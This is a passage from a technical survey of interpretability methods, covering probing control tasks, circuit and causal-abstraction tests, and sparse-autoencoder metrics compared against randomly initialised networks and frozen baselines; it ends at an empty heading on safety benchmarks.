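Here c₁ is the number of times the first word occurs in the review, c₂ the number for the second, and so on. Random vectors with hundreds of entries are almost perpendicular, so the dot product of h with (the vector for "great" minus the vector for "awful") is roughly proportional to how many more times "great" occurs than "awful". A linear probe can find such a direction from labelled reviews and then classify new ones better than chance. The probe learns which words are favourable from the labels, since the untrained network only gives each word a different vector.

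### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be a preposition, for instance. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

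selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A control task can reveal a probe's capacity to memorise because the task is learnable. An ordinary label shuffle would give each occurrence of a word its own random tag, which no probe could predict in new text. The table shows results for three probes on ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
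|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe scored 97.3% on the real tags, 0.1 points above the linear probe, but it learned the random tags almost as well, so its score is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real tags and more than tripled selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real and random tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize a probe, did not improve selectivity.

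Hewitt and Liang also tried an untrained network. It took its word vectors from the trained ELMo, but the layers that combine words with their context had random weights. These are the results with a linear probe:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

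Accuracy on the real tags may understate what training added to ELMo's second layer, which scored only 0.3 points higher than the untrained layers. The probe learned the random tags much less well from the second layer, which suggests that word identities are less accessible there and that the probe relied more on other information to predict the real tags. Training made a clearer difference on a task that depends more on context, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. A simple probe got 89.7% right on ELMo's first layer and 79.9% on the untrained layers.

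The untrained layers had a selectivity of 20.6, so high selectivity does not show that the layer under study learned the property. It is still reasonable to treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, as Barez and colleagues do.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the best probe for a control task simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points less than on the real ones. That gap was the smallest of any probe compared, which made the method look worst, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that high control accuracy may reflect how easily words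 can be identified from the activations, as well as the power of the probe, because each random tag depends on the word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, which avoids setting the probe's size by hand. If the probe has to memorise thousands of arbitrary labels, the message is long even if the probe ends up accurate.

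Researchers still use control tasks, but each control has to rule out the shortcut its probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. For its controls, the paper therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls. The average leads were 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

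### Probing results after comparison with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a language-model version of the salmon experiment. It ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with entirely random weights and averaged the activations for each sentence. It then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the reviewer's opinion, deliberately without correcting for the number of tests. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level. A simple probe also reached what the paper calls nontrivial accuracy in cross-validation, which tests a probe on sentences left out of its training.

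A standard correction should remove the correlations, because each is weak, but it should not remove the probe's success if that success comes from real differences in wording. The paper therefore compared each of three standard probing results with results from 100 randomized networks.

| Property | Model | Randomized weights | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion in film reviews | BERT | All | None |
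| Part of speech | BERT | All | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | All except the embeddings | Final layers |

Probes for opinions beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, so a paper that compared them only with guessing would have claimed a discovery at each layer. The trained model's advantage over the random networks grew across the later layers, and it might be statistically significant in a larger test.

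The part-of-speech result also needs some caution, because a hundred random networks are too few for a Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers. The middle layers pass only if each layer is treated as a separate test. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but they fail because much of it is already in the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

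For places, the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates (R² = 0.45). After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained network's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, although the paper describes the improvement as slight. Both networks had trained embeddings, so this comparison shows only what the later layers add, not how much geography the whole model learned.

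### Many circuits for one behaviour

A probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe finds. A model that sorts reviews by length could still contain some information about the reviewer's opinion. Leavitt and Morcos similarly objected that researchers often assume the properties of single neurons matter without checking. Researchers using causal methods try to check this by changing the network's activations and observing the output.

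One such method looks for a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly performs a task by itself. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes the network as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, the main components of a transformer, and its edges carry the output of one node to another. A circuit keeps some of the edges that connect input to output. To run it, researchers must replace what the missing edges would have carried with zeros or with activations from a similar text that lacks the key information. If the task is to finish "The war began in 1973 and ended in 19", the similar text could replace 1973 with 1901, which rules out almost no endings.

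A faithfulness score measures how closely the circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour. A common version is

faithfulness = average of |model's task score − circuit's task score|

so lower is better, and zero means that the two always score the same. A simpler version, circuit error, is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the circuits with zero error in a network trained to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 with zero error. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit.

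Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement between explanations. In one example, two of the formulas that fit the network differ mainly in where the "not" appears.

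These networks were all trained. Méloux and colleagues also examined networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate, and again found several explanations for the same network, though they give no count. Several explanations of one network can therefore all get a perfect score, whether or not the network was trained. The result does not show that circuit methods report behaviour that a network lacks, because these random networks did compute the gate.

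*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of how this happens. A network has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two nodes, A and B, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output for every input, and so does a circuit with only B. The two are the same size, so choosing the smallest circuit does not decide between them. If a researcher sets X to 0 and forces A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the results of all such changes. In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which changes would distinguish the candidate circuits.

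### Algorithms fitted to random networks

Causal abstraction works in the opposite direction. Researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One of the tests by Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The test has four steps:

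1. Train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, and reserve some of the coordinates for the variable.
2. Run the model on the sentence above and on another in which the first person named is the giver.
3. Copy the reserved coordinates from the second run into the first, convert them back to activations and let the model finish.
4. Check whether the model now answers "Ben", as the algorithm would after the same swap.

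Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted outcome. The researchers applied the method to Pythia models with their initial random weights, which could not do the task at all. With a flexible nonlinear map, the accuracy still reached 100%, and in the largest model tested it was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although that model began to solve the task only around step 3,000. With a linear map, the accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's ability. On another task, comparing pairs of inputs for equality, a small random network also reached over 80% with the most complex map.

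Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under some technical assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any algorithm with any network that solves the task. The proof does not cover the untrained models, because they do not solve the task. Their high scores were found by experiment, and probably have the same cause as a large probe's success at learning random tags. The researchers trained the map on a million swaps, enough for it to learn much of the task itself.

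A further test supports this explanation. The original test sentences were new but reused names from the map's training data. When the researchers used entirely different names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the random model. The trained model still scored perfectly with the nonlinear map and fairly well with the linear one. Testing with new names is therefore an easy and effective check. Allowing only linear maps also helps, but it can miss a variable that the network stores in a nonlinear form.

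### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Shi and colleagues kept the model's trained weights and randomized the circuits instead. They wrote three strict tests for a proposed circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about equally often.
- Independence: after researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
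- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that researchers have added to it.

The tests covered two circuits built into models by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
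| Docstring (completing a code description) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (the "Anna and Ben" task) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (the "ended in 19" task) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The hand-built circuits are useful because the right answer for them is known, and both passed the tests. Despite the failures, the discovered circuits were "far from being random subnetworks" in looser tests that compared them with randomly chosen circuits. Removing a fifth of the edges from two of the discovered circuits made little difference to how well they matched the model.

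A pass is harder to interpret, because each strict test assumes that the circuit has the desired property and looks for evidence against it. A circuit can therefore pass because the tester used too few examples. The random circuits also come from the same trained model, so they can show that one part of the model matters more than another, but not that training created the difference. To show that training did, a tester would have to repeat the whole circuit search on networks with random weights.

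### When a description of a random network is correct

A fair objection to all these comparisons is that an untrained network still performs a computation, so a correct description of it is not a false positive. For example, if a random network happens to compute "exclusive or", a circuit with zero error describes something real. Likewise, a probe can read parts of speech from a random BERT only if the information is there.

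The reply defends claims that a property is present in a network. It does not defend claims that the network learned the property, because the untrained network has it too, or that the network uses the property, because probe accuracy cannot establish use. The reply also fails for the random Pythia models. They cannot do the "Anna and Ben" task, so an algorithm that solves the task does not correctly describe what they compute, no matter how well a trained map makes it fit.

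| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations contain the property | A simple probe beats guessing on new examples |
| Training put the property there | The probe does clearly better than on randomized networks |
| The model uses the property | Changing the property in the activations changes the output, and random changes of the same size do not |
| The model carries out a particular algorithm | Swaps work with new examples and a restricted map, and rival algorithms fit worse |

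A model can use information that it did not have to learn. Opinion probes did no better on BERT than on random networks, but a model fine-tuned to rate films could still rely on the words "great" and "awful", whose embeddings differ even without training. A researcher could test this by removing the information from the activations and checking whether the ratings change (amnesic probing). A change would be good evidence that the model uses the information, provided that removing an equal amount of unrelated information had little effect. If the ratings stayed the same, that would prove little, since silencing A in the network with two copying nodes also leaves the output unchanged.

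## Sparse autoencoders: random features that score as well as learned ones

Researchers who train a probe or test a circuit decide beforehand what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to discover a model's concepts without that guidance, so researchers have no known set of correct concepts to check the results against. They rely on indirect scores instead, and several of these scores stay high even when the language model or part of the autoencoder has random weights.

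Randomizing the language model tests something different from randomizing the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues randomized the language model and fitted new autoencoders to it, as did Karvonen, Rager and colleagues in *SAEBench* (2025). Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. Chanin scored autoencoders at successive stages of training and also scored some on artificial data whose true features were known.

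### The two halves of an autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the model's activations at one token, x, and decides how strongly each latent is active. The decoder holds a direction for each latent, which is a list of numbers as long as x, and adds up the directions of the active latents:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Here z₁ is the strength of the first latent, d₁ is its direction, and b is a constant. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping most of the z values at zero. L0 is the average number of active latents per token.

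The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of x̂) / (variance of x)

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the average activation. Researchers use the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder's directions to change it, so a score that depends on only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't measure the other.

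### Autoencoders fitted to random language models

Heap and colleagues fitted autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the three random versions described earlier, and a negative control in which a trained model received a fresh random vector for every token.

The researchers measured auto-interpretability with a task called fuzzing. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a description of that latent. It is then given other passages with some words marked, and uses the description to judge whether the marked words activate the latent. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder.

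On the largest model, the auto-interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Explained variance was also much closer between the trained and random models than between either and the control. On small models, the trained and random versions matched less closely, with the random versions getting relatively low auto-interpretability scores. The overall pattern held with ten times as much training text for the autoencoders and across a range of dictionary sizes.

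If the control had also scored well, the most likely explanation would have been that the judge accepts any description. It did not, so the random models' scores must come from the link between a word and its vector, which the control destroys.

Heap and colleagues also trained some weaker autoencoders on Pythia-1B, with a dictionary only twice as long as the activation vector instead of 64 times, and four active latents instead of 32. These had clearly lower explained variance than the full-sized autoencoders but similar auto-interpretability scores. Cutting the training text to a million tokens did lower auto-interpretability, mostly in the later layers, so the score can detect some faults.

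### Token entropy

In the untrained checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B, one latent was most active on the word "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. In a fully re-randomized version of the model, another latent responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. The language model described this latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, although "Stark" alone accounts for all three passages.

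A latent like this is easy to predict because it follows one token. Trained models have such latents too, but Heap and colleagues expected them also to have latents for ideas that many different words can express. To measure the difference, they took the passages that activate a latent most and calculated the entropy of its activation over tokens:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on the first distinct token, p₂ the share on the second, and so on. A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

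This measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

Entropy would be a poor score by itself, however, because the noise control had consistently high entropy, as its latents followed no pattern and were active on many tokens. The trained model differed in having a group of latents with both high entropy and high auto-interpretability scores. These latents responded to many different tokens, but their activations could still be predicted from a description. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to be harder to predict.

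Entropy is also computed over tokens rather than meanings. If a tokenizer has separate entries for "small", "Small" and "SMALL", a latent that responds equally to all three has an entropy of about 1.6 bits, even though it represents one word. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and do not treat entropy as a direct measure of abstractness.

### Sparse structure without learning

A random network can give an autoencoder something to find because text is already sparse: any one passage contains only a few of the words in the language. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few items from a long list,

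x = Dz + noise

where the columns of D are the items' directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so the same few items are active. An autoencoder can look for them in the new directions as it would have in the old ones.

This equation leaves out a transformer's nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and standard word vectors through a small random network with a nonlinear step. Autoencoders could describe the word vectors more sparsely after they had passed through the network than before. The same was true of random noise, so the network may have created some of the sparse structure. The experiments do not show how much each effect contributes in a full-sized transformer.

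Two earlier studies found a clearer difference between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers, which fits the weaker overlap on small Pythia models. A later study of models trained on chess games found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because its useful concepts are not necessarily rare. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces, may come up often, while a word like "serendipitous" seldom does. Passing a random-model test on one kind of data is therefore weak evidence that a metric will pass on another.

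### SAEBench and Targeted Probe Perturbation

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with stricter scores. They fitted autoencoders with about 16,000 latents to layer 10 of Pythia-1B, once with its trained weights and once with its weights from before training.

The trained model did much better than the random one on sparse probing, in which a probe is trained on only the latents that best separate texts with a concept, such as a certain profession, from texts without it. The random model's latents did about as well as individual numbers from the raw activations, or worse. The trained model also did much better on Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and on a measure of how well the model's predictions are preserved when reconstructions replace its activations.

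Its lead on auto-interpretability was slight. Karvonen and colleagues used a task called detection, in which the judge predicts which passages activate the latent. They suggest that this choice of task may partly explain why their result differs from that of Heap and colleagues. It is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Heap's team also tried detection and again found similar curves for trained and random models.

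On Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), the random model won. TPP, as explained earlier, removes the latents that matter most to one category's probe and compares the damage to that probe with the damage to the others:

TPP = average accuracy lost by the targeted probe − average accuracy lost by the other probes

Suppose the categories are professions. If removing the latents for dentists lowers the accuracy of the dentist probe by 20 percentage points and that of the other probes by 3, the score is 0.17. A high score should mean that the autoencoder keeps the professions in separate latents.

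Karvonen and colleagues caution against taking the random model's higher score as proof that the metric is bad. They designed TPP to compare autoencoders on the same language model, and probes on a random model start from lower accuracy. In their sparse probing tests, probes on the raw activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

The random model may score higher on TPP because its weaker probe leaves more texts close to its dividing line, where a small change can flip the answer. But that probe also has less accuracy to lose, since it starts at 84% rather than 94%. The single-word latents are another possible cause. On a random model, the dentist probe may rely on a few latents for words such as "dental", and removing them would hardly affect the attorney probe. A trained model may represent the same profession in many overlapping ways, so the remaining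 latents would make up for the missing ones. The random model would then score higher because it has less to remove. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

If a random language model can produce good scores, a random dictionary might too. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on real activations from trained models with three baselines:

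- Frozen decoder: every latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder and constants learn.
- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what each latent responds to. The autoencoder learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction has to stay at or above 0.8. After each training step, the program pulls back any direction that has moved too far.

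The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from observing an ordinary autoencoder during training. After 5% of training, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. Besides explained variance, auto-interpretability and sparse probing, the researchers measured causal editing with a test called RAVEL. For example, an edit might swap latent values between "Paris" and "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

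The paper's headline comparisons set the best baseline on each measure against the fully trained autoencoder:

| Measure | Best baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The gap in auto-interpretability scores is small even after accounting for chance. Guessing would score 0.50, because half of the test passages activated the latent.

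No single baseline achieved all four results, though. The next table shows each baseline's results separately for BatchTopK, a common type of autoencoder, with an L0 of 160. It also includes stricter versions of the soft-frozen decoder and two kinds of frozen decoder. One samples all directions evenly, and the other samples more of the directions in which real activations vary most.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
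|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, even directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, matched to activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

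The first five rows are ordered by how much the decoder can learn, from freely to not at all. Explained variance falls at every step. Causal editing scores hold steady at first, then drop well below the trained decoder's score. Sparse probing scores don't follow the same order, since the completely frozen decoder beats all three soft-frozen ones.

Sparse probing is the clearest failure. Guessing would score 0.50, so the better frozen decoder keeps about 87% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because a few of its tens of thousands of latents will match almost any concept by chance. The dead salmon study showed the same problem with voxels. However, the activations here came from a real language model, so the random latents are responding to things the model did learn.

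### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The strongest results come from the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters how much that decoder can learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculated a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given true feature lies close enough to some latent's starting point for that latent to match it exactly. They conclude that the decoder must work by combining nearly random directions rather than finding features.

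However, an exact match is a very strict requirement. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and also have a cosine of 0.6 with a new direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can learn a great deal, going from almost unrelated to a feature to a cosine of 0.6 with it. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, it can reach at most 0.31, and causal editing had already begun to decline at that setting.

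The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.78 on causal editing at an L0 of 320, while fully trained autoencoders scored about 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher L0 settings. But the 0.78 comes from a single run, and scores at an L0 of 160 had standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.05 across three seeds, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The strictly frozen decoder scored only 0.57 to 0.62.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The fully trained autoencoder had significantly higher explained variance than the baseline in all 30 comparisons, and it was significantly better in 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. It is therefore too strong to say in general that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, because the gaps are often real, though small.

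One of the Llama results shows a problem with the causal editing score itself. On one layer, an autoencoder with a frozen decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and probing accuracy of 0.500, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing. The fully trained autoencoder of the same type scored 0.527. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail at every intended change but preserve everything else. The metric could therefore barely distinguish a good autoencoder from a useless one on that layer.

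### Recovering features that are known in advance

The true features of real language models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, the ideal settings for the task, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

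The tests covered four types of autoencoder, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number active for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found three. TopK recovered 99.9%, which shows that the task was possible. The researchers attribute its success to its fixed limit on the number of active latents per input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

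In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the underlying features.

TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions were about as competitive as those of the other types. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those in a language model. On SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial data with related features, TopK again came first:

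| Type, with L0 of 20 | Explained variance | Average best cosine with true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Explained variance ranks the four types correctly here, although anyone judging by its values would greatly overestimate how many features they found. A metric can therefore be useful for comparing autoencoders without being evidence that any of them has found the true features.

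### Scores that fall as training continues

An autoencoder should generally get better as it trains, so its early checkpoints can serve as degraded versions of the later ones. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations and scored checkpoints along the way. Scores for reconstruction, sparse probing and auto-interpretability all improved with training, but TPP and SCR scores often got worse.

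The direction depended on how many latents the test removed. The table gives the change in TPP for every billion tokens of training.

| Latents removed | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, L0 of 50 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.046 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, L0 of 100 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.056 | −0.062 |
| Matryoshka, L0 of 50 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.028 | −0.026 |
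| Matryoshka, L0 of 100 | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.029 | −0.046 |

TPP improved for all four autoencoders with 10 latents removed, the usual setting, but declined for all four with 50 or more removed. Testing at only one setting would have missed this reversal.

SCR asks whether an autoencoder can remove a bias from a probe. In one version, a researcher trains a probe to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so the probe can succeed by detecting gender. The researcher then sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the probe on a balanced set of people:

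SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If removing latents raises a probe's accuracy from 70% to 79%, and a probe trained on balanced data gets 95%, the spurious correlation removal (SCR) score is 0.36, because removal closed 9 points of a 25-point gap. With 10 latents removed, SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens on the two BatchTopK autoencoders. With 50 or more removed, it fell on all four autoencoders.

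Chanin writes that these declines imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. The slopes do not establish this, because they exclude the untrained checkpoint and the first 100 million tokens. In a separate test with 10 latents removed, an autoencoder with random weights scored close to zero on both metrics. It is more likely that scores rise early in training and then decline, which a comparison of only the first and last checkpoints could miss.

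The decline could also partly reflect a real loss of quality. Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR usually gets worse as dictionaries grow. They suspect that broad latents split into narrower ones, so no small group covers a whole concept. Longer training could have the same effect, but we can't tell from checkpoints whether the loss is real, because nobody knows the true quality of each one.

### A perfect autoencoder that ranks below trained ones

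Chanin therefore used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. The study included 35 autoencoders of five types, along with an "oracle" with the exact directions and activations of the first 4,096 true features. For each metric, Chanin calculated the rank correlation between the trained autoencoders' scores and how closely their directions matched the true ones.

| Latents removed | 10 | 100 | 500 |
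|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, features outside the dictionary | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 10 latents removed, SCR ranked the trained autoencoders in roughly the right order but placed the oracle below 11 of the 35. With 500 removed, better autoencoders tended to score worse, probably because a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for a simple feature, so the other 499 removed latents represent something else. Removing them may do the most damage when each latent represents a different feature.

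At its usual setting, TPP was unrelated to how well the learned directions matched the true ones. It did better on a negative control made up of features too rare for the autoencoders to be expected to learn, which suggests that it was picking up some mixture of features. At 500 latents, TPP correlated at +0.60 with the accuracy of the directions but at −0.49 with whether latents were active at the right times, so whether it tracked quality depends on which of the two defines quality.

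Sparse probing did much better. With 16 latents, its correlation with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones was +0.49 for single features and +0.87 for combinations of features. But nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 on single features, even though the accuracy of their directions varied widely, so that test could barely distinguish between them.

The artificial data also have limits. When Chanin changed how often features were active or how much their strength varied, the correlation for SCR at its usual setting ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though each trial used only five trained autoencoders. Auto-interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so this method cannot test them.

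### Deliberately damaged autoencoders

An appendix to Chanin's audit contains the most direct degradation test of these metrics. The test uses two damaged copies of a published autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. The first keeps the encoder but has its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, so each latent adds the wrong direction. The second has random weights, with a threshold that keeps L0 at about the original 125. The table gives averages over three runs.

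| Metric | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the two probing scores or the auto-interpretability score because these metrics measure when latents are active and never use the decoder. A researcher who wants to steer a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations could not tell from these scores that every direction was wrong.

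SCR and RAVEL clearly detected both kinds of damage. TPP fell almost to zero for both, but the intact autoencoder's score was so low and variable that, with three runs each, neither drop reached the smallest reliable difference of about 0.05. SCR's good result here does not outweigh its failures on training checkpoints and artificial data, because distinguishing a wrecked autoencoder from a working one is much easier than ranking two working ones.

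The scores for random weights also need a baseline. SAEBench's standard auto-interpretability test uses 14 passages per latent, 10 of them chosen at random. A judge that called every passage inactive would get about 10 of the 14 right, or 0.714, so the random autoencoder's 0.694 is no better than a constant answer. Without this baseline, 0.694 looks respectable, only a tenth below the intact autoencoder's score. Chanin gives a similar warning about the two probing scores, where a random autoencoder that scores 0.74 could be mistaken for a weak but meaningful one.

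Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics in the audit. It is a version of sparse probing that covers 113 datasets instead of five and uses cross-validation to choose the probe's settings. Even so, it was poor at distinguishing close variants of the same autoencoder. Chanin advises against using TPP and SCR at all.

### Metrics on trial, not autoencoders

None of these results shows that trained autoencoders are no better than random ones. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that autoencoders fail to capture what a language model has learned, and their entropy analysis suggests that autoencoders do capture some of it. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

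The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Heap and colleagues used only the Pythia family, and Chanin followed training on a single layer of Gemma-2-2B. Neither study tested the scores on autoencoders for the largest commercial models.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new type of autoencoder also train all three frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings. The researcher should then score all four autoencoders on every metric offered as evidence, repeat the comparison with several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each metric separately instead of a single pass or fail. These baselines all use a trained language model, so anyone claiming that the latents reflect what the language model learned also needs to test an autoencoder fitted to a language model with random weights.

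## Safety benchmarks: noise, incoherence and refusal

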